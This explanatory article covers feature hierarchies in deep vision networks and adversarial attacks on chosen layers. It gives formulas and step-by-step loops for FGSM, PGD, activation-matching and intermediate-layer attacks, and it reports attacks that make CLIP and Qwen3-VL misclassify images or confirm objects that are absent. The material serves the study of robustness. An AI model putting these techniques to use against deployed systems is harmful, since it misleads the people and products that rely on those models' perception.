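# Feature hierarchies in deep networks and adversarial attacks aimed at particular layers

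## What are layers, features and adversarial examples?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through a long series of simple calculations. Programmers choose the general form of these calculations, and training on examples sets the millions of adjustable numbers in them, called weights. In networks for vision, the early calculations tend to respond to edges and textures and the late ones to object parts and whole categories, an ordering researchers call a feature hierarchy. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network get it wrong. Some attacks target one chosen step in the series, and so one level of the feature hierarchy, instead of the final answer.

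### A network as a chain of layers

Call the input x. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, x is a list of 150,528 numbers: one brightness value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A network f with L layers is then a chain of functions,

f(x) = g_L( … g_2( g_1(x) ) … ),

in which each g is one layer. It takes the numbers that the layer before it produced and computes new ones. The numbers that come out of layer l are its activations, f_l(x) = g_l( … g_1(x) ). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote networks in this form and analysed AlexNet that way. AlexNet is the network whose result in the 2012 ImageNet contest, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, drew wide attention to deep learning. It has eight layers with weights. The first passes 96 small filters, each 11 by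 11 pixels, over the image, and the last puts out 1,000 numbers, one per category. These final numbers are the class scores, and the category with the highest score is the network's prediction.

Layers come in a few standard types. A fully connected layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector b and, in the common version, replaces negative results with zero: g(z) = max(0, Wz + b). A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a filter that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the image. A residual layer adds its result to its own input, g(z) = z + h(z), which gives early information a direct route to later layers. Transformer layers work on a set of vectors. A vision transformer obtains these by cutting the image into patches of fixed size, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan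 and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes. Each transformer layer first computes a new version of every vector as a weighted mixture drawn from all of them (self-attention), then puts each vector separately through a small fully connected network. Each of these two steps has a residual connection around it, but the chain above still describes the network if the whole block counts as a single layer.

A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction in activation space responds to. A unit is one number among a layer's activations, and a direction is a weighted combination of units. The inclusion of directions in this definition goes back to an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. They picked the images outside the training set that activated a single unit most strongly, then did the same for random combinations of units. In both cases the chosen images shared a visible property, such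 as a rounded upper stroke in handwritten digits. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, and that single units have no special status in it. Their evidence was a few rows of pictures judged by eye, so it is more a reason to be careful about interpreting units one at a time than a measurement.

Researchers test which categories can be read from a layer by freezing the network and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on that layer's activations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses this method at the end of three vision models that were not built for ImageNet classification, and *DINOv3* (2025) uses it to compare recent vision models. The method works at any depth. High accuracy shows that a linear formula can extract the category from the activations, but it does not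 show that the network's later layers use that information.

The loss J(x, y) is a number that grows as the network's prediction for input x gets further from the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇_x J, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient for all pixels in one pass from the last layer to the first. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

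### The discovery

Attacks on simple classifiers go back at least to 2004, when the victim was a spam filter, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recall. For deep networks the starting point is the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class t:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to class(x + r) = t, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

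Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. They could not solve this exactly for a deep network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser that balanced keeping r small against lowering the loss for class t. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, it found an adversarial example nearly indistinguishable from the original. They altered a series of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet classified each one as "ostrich".

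Two control experiments by Szegedy and colleagues strengthened the result. In the first, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable to people, but a network still classified about 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. The second experiment tested whether the weakness was specific to one network. The researchers split the training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples built for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network trained on the second. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused under 3%.

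### The perturbation budget

Most later work limits how far each pixel value may move, instead of minimising the total length of the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. The condition ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε means that no value in the altered image x′ differs from its value in the original x by more than ε. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale this range to 0–1, so one step in the file equals 1/255.

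With a budget of 8/255, which Rando and colleagues give as the typical example, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, or by about 3% of the full range in either direction. At 4/255, the range shrinks to 116 to 124. At 1/255, each value can only drop by one, stay the same or rise by one, as *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) points out.

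*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why errors at this scale are a serious failure. An eight-bit image already discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a change below that precision. The budget only approximates "looks the same to a person", and a real attacker can also rotate a picture or cover part of it. Rando and colleagues therefore treat resistance within the budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

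### How an attacker finds the change

The optimiser of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient once and keeps only the sign of each entry, adding ε to a pixel value if raising it would raise the loss and subtracting ε if raising it would lower the loss. Almost every value therefore changes by the full amount allowed. The method came from an argument that networks behave almost linearly near a given input, so that many tiny changes add up. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step in an eight-bit image, it made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, misclassify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the brightness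 range is a large change, which Goodfellow and colleagues defended by arguing that the digits are essentially black and white and people can still read them easily.

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient shifts as soon as the image does. The iterated attack therefore takes a smaller step α, computes the gradient afresh and repeats:

x_{k+1} = clip( x_k + α · sign(∇_x J(x_k, y)) ), starting from x_0 = x.

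Clipping pulls every value back to within ε of the original and keeps it inside the legal range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the red value of 120 can reach 128 in four steps; if a fifth step takes it to 130, clipping returns it to 128. This family of attacks is usually called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, used the same loop of stepping and clipping but computed the loss at an internal layer. To compare models, researchers now often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings for the tester to choose.

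Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which raise the loss for the correct class and accept whatever wrong class results. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class t in advance and lowers the loss for it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step version as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇_x J(x, t)). A successful targeted attack is harder to notice than an untargeted one. Zhang and colleagues observe that it produces a coherent, plausible output in which a human auditor finds few signs of tampering.

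All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients. Without that access, the attacker can try a transfer attack, which means building the example on a different model, the source, and submitting it to the victim in the hope that it works there too. Huang and colleagues note that transfer attacks nearly always succeed less often than white-box ones, and suggest that the attack has overfitted to the source. White-box access can still be a realistic assumption. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many deployed systems build on public models such as CLIP, a network that matches images with text and whose weights anyone can download.

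### Current vision models

The weakness persists more than a decade later. Liu and colleagues found that the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP without any defence fell from 59.69% on clean images to 1.15% under a ten-step white-box attack with a budget of only 1/255. Zhang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL, a recent model that answers questions about images. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the attacker's chosen object, confirmed its presence and denied that the original object was there. With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded in 38.2% of 469 image pairs, and in 80.6% the model at least confirmed the presence of the attacker's object.

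Adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet models trained this way. On a sample of 1,000 images, the models' accuracy ranges from 71.0% to 79.7% without an attack and from 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Rando and colleagues describe even this toy problem of small perturbations as "largely unsolved to this day".

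These figures measure a weakness in the models more than the security of a finished product. All the attackers had full access to the weights, and Zhang and colleagues did not require their altered images to survive compression or rescaling, which images often undergo before they reach a deployed system.

### Three meanings of "attacking a layer"

The phrase covers three procedures that have little in common beyond the chosen layer l.

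In a layer-targeted attack, the attacker still changes the input within the budget, but computes the change from the activations f_l(x) instead of the class scores. One goal is to push f_l(x′) as far as possible from f_l(x). Another is to bring it close to the activations of a different image. Zhang and colleagues did this in the attack on Qwen3-VL, where they matched the vectors that the language part of the model receives, position by position, to those of a target picture. The attacker controls only the pixels, so can reach only activations that some permitted image produces.

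In an activation attack, the researcher adds a perturbation η directly to a layer's output instead of to the image, then runs the remaining layers on f_l(x) + η. There may be no image that produces these activations, and someone who can only submit images cannot carry out the attack. It is mainly used in training. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on adversarial examples for each layer's outputs and initially observed that those for higher layers helped most. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the size of the activations was not limited, training made them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size became negligible. A budget of 8/255 has a definite meaning for a pixel, but activations have no such natural scale, so pixel and activation budgets are not comparable.

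The third procedure has the opposite aim. The researcher looks for an image that produces the same activations at layer l as a natural image, with no limit on how much the two images differ. Such an image is called a model metamer. If the activations match exactly, every later layer receives the same values and the class scores are the same, however different the two images look to a person.

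## How do deep networks build more abstract features from layer to layer?

The feature hierarchy emerges as training adjusts all the weights together to lower a single loss. Programmers do not decide which layer should respond to edges and which to dogs. "More abstract" is a loose description of what changes with depth, but researchers can measure how accurately a linear probe predicts an image's category from a layer's activations, how little those activations change when something irrelevant in the image changes, and how closely the layer's features are tied to the task the network was trained on.

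### What each layer responds to

First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so researchers can print them as small pictures. Most look like striped patches, called Gabor filters, which respond to edges at one angle, or like blobs of colour. Filters in later layers act on activations, so they can't be pictured this way. To see what these layers respond to, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activations in later layers back to the pixels. They put a photograph through an eight-layer network closely modelled on AlexNet, kept one activation in the chosen layer, set all the others there to zero and passed the result back down, layer by layer. The main obstacle was pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and so cannot be reversed exactly. Zeiler and Fergus recorded where each largest value had been and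 put values back in those places on the way down. The resulting picture shows the parts of the photograph that caused the activation.

Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what activated a random selection of filters in layers 2 to 5, using each filter's nine strongest responses to ImageNet's validation images. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to printed text and textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in varied poses. For one filter in layer 5, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that the filter was responding to grass in the background. To check the pictures, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the photograph, and the filter's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that the picture showed.

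This method can only show patterns that occur in real photographs. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google researchers instead started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels along the gradient of one unit's activation. Adversarial attacks use a similar loop, but they follow the gradient of the loss and limit the total change to the image. Without constraints, this optimisation produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly, which the researchers consider closely related to adversarial examples. To get recognisable pictures, they had to suppress fine detail or require the unit to keep responding after small random shifts and rotations. The resulting pictures therefore show only part of what can activate a unit.

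The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers GoogLeNet layer by layer. The network's early modules, 3a and 3b, respond to small patches of texture, and responses to parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes, first appear in 4a. A single image can give the wrong idea of what a unit detects. One unit in 4a seemed to respond to the top of a dog's head, but when the researchers generated several different images for it, the common element was fur texture. The real photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon.

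### From edges to a dog's head

Pictures show what a unit responds to but not how the network computes the response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) work out the computation from the weights that connect features in successive layers. They call a group of features connected this way a circuit. Most of their examples come from GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1.

One path in this network builds a dog-head detector from edge detectors. First-layer units each respond to a short edge at one angle. Two layers later, some units detect short curves by combining edges whose angle turns gradually from one position to the next. The next layer has units that combine short curves to detect small circles, and some of these units act as eye detectors. Later layers combine eyes with snout, fur and tongue to detect a head.

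Olah and colleagues examined the weights most closely for curves. A full curve detector responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. It receives the output of each kind of short-curve unit through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. For short curves in a similar orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, so the detector responds most when short curves line up along that path. Short curves in the opposite orientation have negative weights there and reduce the response. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building a network with hand-set weights. Its curve units responded to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations roughly as the learned ones did, which is strong evidence for the account.

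A network must also recognize a dog's head whether it faces left or right. Olah and colleagues were surprised to find that GoogLeNet does this with two mirrored sets of units spanning three layers, one for each direction. The two sets inhibit each other at each step, and units at the end of the circuit take positive input from both, so they respond to a head facing either way. A network could instead cover both directions by adding up eyes, fur and snout wherever they occur, but it would then respond to a jumble of parts. GoogLeNet's units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side.

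The evidence for the dog circuit is weaker than for curves. When *Zoom In* appeared, the circuit had not yet been tested by editing its weights, and some units that detect parts of a head also influence the final units more directly. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in GoogLeNet, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features.

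### Measuring the change with depth

Zeiler and Fergus also measured how well image categories can be predicted from each layer of their ImageNet network with linear probes. They trained the probes on two other photo datasets, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. ImageNet shares a few images with these datasets, so they first removed those images from the network's training data and retrained the network.

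| Layer | Accuracy on Caltech-101 | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Accuracy rises steadily up to layer 5, and after that only on the larger collection. All the information in layer 7 was already present in layer 1, because each layer computes its output from the one before. The later layers change the form of that information, so that a weighted sum can separate categories that only a complicated formula could separate in the early activations.

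Deeper layers are also less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the image. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs, small changes dramatically altered the first layer's activations but had much less effect on layer 7. The final prediction was stable under shifts and changes of scale, but generally not under rotation. Convolution and pooling help the network tolerate shifts, but the architecture has no comparable mechanism for rotation.

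A test with five dog photographs suggests that some information about parts fades near the end of the network. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in each photograph and compared the changes in activations between dogs. In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose produced a more consistent change than covering a random spot, with scores of 0.067 to 0.079 against 0.107, where lower means more consistent. The difference almost vanished in layer 7, where the scores were 0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073. They suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds, though five photographs can't establish that.

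The third measure is how useful a layer's features are for other tasks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this by moving layers from one network to another. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If the copied features are general, the new network should be as accurate as one trained on B from the start, which reached 62.5%. As a control, they also froze network B's own first n layers and retrained the layers above them on B.

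Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost without loss. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and more clearly from layer 4 to layer 7. Specialisation does not explain all of this loss, because in the control, networks that kept their own first four or five layers also lost accuracy on an unchanged task. Yosinski and colleagues explain this by co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers in the middle of a network adjust to each other during training, and new upper layers cannot recover the arrangement on their own. They attribute most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 to co-adaptation, and most at layers 6 and 7 to features specific to A.

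Two random halves of ImageNet make similar tasks because, for example, both contain several kinds of cat. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points at the last transplanted layer, compared with 8 for the random split. Features from the distant task still worked better than random filters, which reduced accuracy to near chance once they filled three layers. How general a feature is therefore depends on the pair of tasks, though both tasks here used ImageNet photographs. The experiment supports a gradual shift from general to specific features.

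### The Random Hierarchy Model

These experiments describe the hierarchy but don't explain why training produces one or why it helps. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary function grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and images have thousands. Learnable tasks must therefore have some structure that networks exploit. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied one candidate, hierarchical structure, using artificial data whose hierarchy they knew exactly.

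Cagnetta and colleagues call their construction the Random Hierarchy Model. It starts with one of n_c class labels and replaces the label with a group of s high-level features, much as one might describe a picture by a face, a body and a background. Each class has m equally valid groups, called synonyms. The model then replaces each high-level feature with a group of s features from the level below, again in one of m ways, and so on for L levels. The lowest level is the input, a string of d = s^L symbols. At every level the features come from a vocabulary of v symbols. The rules are drawn at random at the start, but no two features can share a synonym, so the string always determines the class.

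Take 10 classes, with m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. The label becomes a pair of features, the pair becomes four, and the four become a string of eight symbols. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 rewritings with eight options each, which gives 8^7 = 2,097,152 strings per class and 20,971,520 in total. In general the number of possible inputs is

P_max = n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

The vocabulary in this example needs at least nine symbols, because ten classes with eight synonyms each require 80 different pairs, and nine symbols give 81.

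Cagnetta and colleagues then trained networks on samples of such strings. They defined the data requirement P* as the smallest training set that brings the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. For deep convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, the measurements closely followed

P* ≈ n_c · m^L,

whatever the size of the vocabulary. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results. In the example, P* is 10 × 8³ = 5,120, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. The formula is exact only in the limit of large m, so 5,120 is an estimate. A fourth level would double the string to 16 symbols and raise the number of possible inputs to about 3.5 × 10^14, yet the requirement would rise only eightfold, to 40,960.

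Deep networks need fewer training examples only if they learn new features at each level. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to P_max, which grows exponentially with the length of the string. So did deep networks when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a regime where the internal features hardly change.

#### How a network finds the synonyms

A natural solution is to undo the rewriting from the bottom. If the network can identify which pairs of symbols are synonyms, it can replace each pair with the single feature that produced it. A string of eight symbols becomes four, then two, then the class. However, the network receives only strings and class labels, not the intermediate features.

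Counting how often each pair of symbols occurs in each class helps identify synonyms. Because the rules are random, a given pair in the first two positions of the string occurs more often in some of the ten classes than in others. Its synonyms have the same pattern across classes, since they come from the same feature and nothing higher up depends on which synonym occurs. Pairs with matching patterns are therefore very probably synonyms.

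The pattern is visible only if it is stronger than the chance variation in the training sample. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the true differences between classes as

signal ≈ (m^L / (m·v))^(−1/2).

Of P training examples, about P / (n_c·m·v) belong to a given class and contain a given pair in a given position. The relative error in such a count is

noise ≈ (P / (n_c·m·v))^(−1/2).

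Signal and noise are equal when P = n_c·m^L, the number found in the experiments. The vocabulary size v cancels, which explains why it did not matter. In the example with nine symbols, a sample of 5,120 strings contains each pair in each position about seven times per class, and signal and noise are both about 0.375.

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network given a single group of symbols. In the first training step, the change in the weights for a group depends only on how often that group occurs with each class. With enough data, synonyms have equal counts, so the network responds to them in the same way from then on. This argument covers only one step for one group, and the evidence for full networks comes from experiments.

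To test whether trained networks really stop distinguishing synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues measured

S = ⟨‖f_l(x) − f_l(x̃)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_l(x) − f_l(u)‖²⟩,

where x̃ is the input x with all its groups at one level of the hierarchy replaced by random synonyms, u is an unrelated input, and the brackets denote an average. A value of 0 means that layer l does not register the replacement, and a value near 1 means that the replacement changes the layer as much as a different input would. In a network trained on a hierarchy of three levels, S fell towards zero from layer 2 onwards for synonyms at the lowest level, from layer 3 for the next level and from layer 4 for the highest. All of these fell at about the same training-set size, and the test error fell with them. This is the most precise sense of "abstract" in any of this work: a layer is abstract to the extent that its activations keep the feature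 and drop the version in which it appeared.

Cagnetta and colleagues also made a version of the data in which every group occurs equally often in every class. This keeps the hierarchy, but counting groups no longer gives any information about the class. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even with over 90% of all possible inputs in the training set. So a hierarchy in the data is not enough for learning, and low-level features must also correlate with the class.

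The link to real images is much looser. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume L = 3 and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. These values imply a requirement of about 1,000 to 30,000 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose the values because they seemed reasonable, not from measurements, and the range is so wide that the real number would be unlikely to fall outside it. The model also leaves out the ambiguous parts and very unequal feature frequencies found in real images.

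### Sparse features and small deformations

In the Random Hierarchy Model, moving a symbol by one place can change the class, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog if one ear moves a few pixels. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, removed this difference by adding empty space to the model. They reasoned that a few lines can define a drawing, and that its subject stays recognisable when the distances between those lines change slightly.

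In the sparse model, every informative feature sits at a random position in a small patch whose other s₀ positions are empty. Empty positions produce only empty positions at the next level down. With s = 2, L = 3 and s₀ = 1, the string has 64 positions, and only eight contain a symbol. Shifting the symbols within their patches does not affect the class, and is a simple version of a smooth deformation.

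The empty space increases the amount of data a network needs. For a convolutional network, Tomasini and Wyart found

P* ≈ C · (s₀ + 1)² · n_c · m^L,

where C is a constant. For a network with the same local connections but separate weights at each position, the factor was (s₀ + 1)^L, multiplied by a constant that depends on s and L. Sharing one filter across positions therefore saves more data as the hierarchy gets deeper. Tomasini and Wyart can explain the factor for separate weights: most of the time, a weight attached to one position receives an empty place and learns nothing. They have no explanation yet for the square in the convolutional case.

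They measured sensitivity to shifts with the same kind of ratio as S. Their main finding was that networks became insensitive to shifts and to synonyms at the same training-set size, which was also the size at which the networks solved the task. Standard architectures such as VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet behaved the same way. Synonyms and shifted copies of one feature all have the same correlation with the class, so whatever lets the network group the synonyms also lets it group the copies.

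This could explain an earlier finding that, among common architectures trained on the real images in CIFAR-10, those less sensitive to small deformations make fewer errors. If so, tolerance of deformations is a sign that the network has learned the hierarchy. Only half of the prediction has been tested on photographs so far, because there is no established way to swap one version of a visual feature for another. Tomasini and Wyart suggest that image generators might provide one. They measured the average effect of random shifts and swaps, whereas an attacker searches for the worst change available, so a layer can be very stable by their measure and still be easy to disturb on purpose.

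### Where the hierarchy is loose

In the networks trained on artificial data, each level of the hierarchy has its own layer, but levels and layers match less neatly in networks for photographs. Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from AlexNet and trained the shortened networks from scratch. They counted an error when the correct category was not among the network's five highest-scoring categories. Removing layers 3 and 4 raised the error rate from 18.1% to 22.1%, and removing layers 6 and 7 raised it to 22.4%, but removing all four raised it to 50.1%. The network needs a certain depth, but no kind of feature depends on one particular layer.

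Units do not match features one to one. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a unit that detects cars from windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, which is an example of superposition.

Vision transformers depart further from the pattern. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared them with ResNets, convolutional networks made of residual layers. Most of the models had learned from JFT-300M, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Raghu and colleagues needed a way to compare layers that have different numbers of units. They put the same images through both layers and computed, for each layer, a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of images.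 If K and M are the two tables after centring, their similarity score is

CKA = ⟨K, M⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖M‖),

where ⟨K, M⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The score is 1 if both layers arrange the images in the same way.

Activations in ResNets fell into distinct stages, with low similarity between early and late layers, while those in vision transformers were similar across most of the network. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's, so the transformer reached comparable activations in fewer layers. The transformer's last layers did not resemble any layers in the ResNet.

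Part of the reason is how much of the image a layer can combine information from. An early convolutional filter covers a few neighbouring pixels, and the region that influences a unit grows gradually with depth. Self-attention can use any patch of the image, even in the first layer. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest transformer layers contain both attention heads that focus on nearby patches and heads that attend across the whole image, while the heads in the highest layers all attend globally. The more local a head in the first layer was, the more its activations resembled those of early ResNet layers.

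Transformers have to learn this local processing, which convolution builds in. Raghu and colleagues found that large transformers trained only on ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images, did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and were also much less accurate. They take this to suggest that combining local information first is important for good performance, although the shortage of data could have harmed accuracy in other ways.

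Residual connections account for much of the uniformity. A residual layer computes g(z) = z + h(z), so the ratio ‖z‖/‖h(z)‖ compares what passes through unchanged with what the layer adds. This ratio was much higher in the vision transformer than in the ResNet. The transformer also preserved information about position. Each vector in its last block was still most similar to its own patch of the image, whereas positions in a ResNet's final features were much less distinct. To test the effect of residual connections, Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without them in one block. The layers before that block then had very little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the connections from a middle block reduced performance by only about 4%, so a transformer can classify images nearly as well without carrying its early activations through the whole network.

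## How is a perturbation aimed at a particular layer?

An attacker who wants to disturb the eye and fur detectors in the middle of a network can change only the input pixels. A layer-targeted attack therefore keeps the loop of small steps and clipping from projected gradient descent, but replaces the output loss with an objective to raise or lower, a single number computed from the activations of layer l. These attacks differ mainly in how they compute the objective, and each choice rests on assumptions about what the layer contains and how the rest of the network uses it.

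### The loop

The attacker works through these steps:

1. Run the clean image x through the network as far as layer l and store f_l(x).
2. Choose an objective O on the activations of that layer.
3. Run the current image x_k as far as layer l and compute the gradient of O with respect to the activations there.
4. Backpropagate this gradient from layer l to the pixels, which gives ∇_x O, one number per pixel value.
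5. Move each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that improves O, clip the result to the budget and the legal range, and return to step 3.

For an objective that the attacker wants to lower, one round is

x_{k+1} = clip( x_k − α · sign(∇_x O(f_l(x_k))) ),

and for one to raise, the minus becomes a plus.

One round can be worked out by hand for an image of two pixels and a layer with two units. The activations are (1, 1) and the attacker wants (2, 0), so the objective is the squared distance between them, 1² + 1² = 2. Suppose the first activation rises by 3 for every 1 added to the first pixel and falls by 1 for every 1 added to the second. The second activation rises by 2 for every 1 added to the second pixel and does not depend on the first. The gradient of the objective with respect to the activations is (−2, 2). Backpropagation multiplies it by these rates, which gives 3 ·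 (−2) = −6 for the first pixel and (−1) · (−2) + 2 · 2 = 6 for the second. To reduce the objective, the attacker therefore brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, each by α. With α = 0.1, the activations become (1.4, 0.8) and the squared distance drops from 2 to 1.

In general, ∇_x O = D_lᵀ v, where v is the gradient of O with respect to the activations and D_l is the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value. Layers after l do not appear in this formula, so if the objective depends only on f_l, the attacker can cut the network off at layer l and needs neither its class scores nor the image's correct label.

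Many of these attacks also use momentum. Instead of the latest gradient alone, the attacker keeps a running sum,

m_{k+1} = m_k + ∇_x O / ‖∇_x O‖₁,

and steps along the sign of that sum. Dividing by the sum of absolute values gives every round the same weight, so a direction that keeps coming back outweighs one that appears once.

### Small in the image, large at the layer

The budget ε limits changes to the pixels but not to the activations. AlexNet's first filters each cover 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 values. Suppose every weight in such a filter is +1 or −1. If each value moves by 8/255 in the direction of its weight, the changes add up and move the filter's output by about 11.4. Changes of the same size with random signs use the same budget, but they mostly cancel and typically move the output by about 0.6.

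Larger perturbations generally work better, but enlarging one in the image makes it more visible. The size of the disturbance in a layer's activations has no such fixed link to visibility, so an attacker can look for a much larger disturbance there without making the perturbation easier to see. Huang and colleagues based the Intermediate Level Attack on this difference.

A large disturbance at layer l still doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because the remaining layers may suppress it. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop version of the same work, suggests that a disturbance that looks roughly like random noise at layer l only weakens on its way to the output. An objective therefore has to specify a useful direction as well as a large change.

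### Matching another image

One way to specify a direction is to copy it from a real image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, take a source image x and a guide image x_g that shows something else, and solve

minimise ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x‖_∞ < δ.

The attack used a general-purpose optimiser with a limit on the change to each pixel, instead of signed steps. A limit of δ = 10 out of 255 worked for most images, networks and layers, and was raised only for layers close to the input. Those layers probably needed a higher limit because each early unit depends on a small patch of the image. To match the guide image's activations there, the attacker would have to nearly reproduce the guide, which the pixel limit prevents. Later units combine large regions, so there are more ways to reach the same activations.

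*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same distance but lets the attacker replace f_l(x_g) with any vector t, so t could be an average over several images.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea into an attack on networks whose weights the attacker does not know. Their Activation Attack lowers

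O = ‖f_l(x_t) − f_l(x′)‖₂,

where x_t is an image of the class that the attacker wants the victim to report. They take ten momentum steps of size ε/10. Ten such steps cannot exceed the budget, so they clip only to the legal brightness range. To find x_t, they keep a small library of images for each class, 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They pick a target class at random and then choose the library image whose activations at layer l lie furthest from those of the source.

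Inkawhich and colleagues list the assumptions behind this objective. Changing the activations at layer l must change the classification, although the formula has no term for the class. The budget must also be large enough to move the activations into the target class's region. For the perturbation to work on a second network, the deep layers of both networks must have learned similar features, so that disturbing a feature in one disturbs it in the other. The direction from the source's class to the target's class must also be similar in both networks. Inkawhich and colleagues support the assumption about similar features with the transplant experiments of Yosinski and colleagues, which showed that copied early layers remain useful for other tasks.

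The Activation Attack's main weakness is that it depends on a single target picture. The distance counts every activation at every position, so if the picture shows a plane at the upper left in front of clouds, the attack uses part of its allowed perturbation to match the clouds and the plane's position, which aren't necessary for the class "plane". *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) later named this reliance on one carefully selected sample as a limitation.

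### Moving away from the clean activations

An attacker who accepts any wrong answer can leave out the second image and simply maximise

O = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₂.

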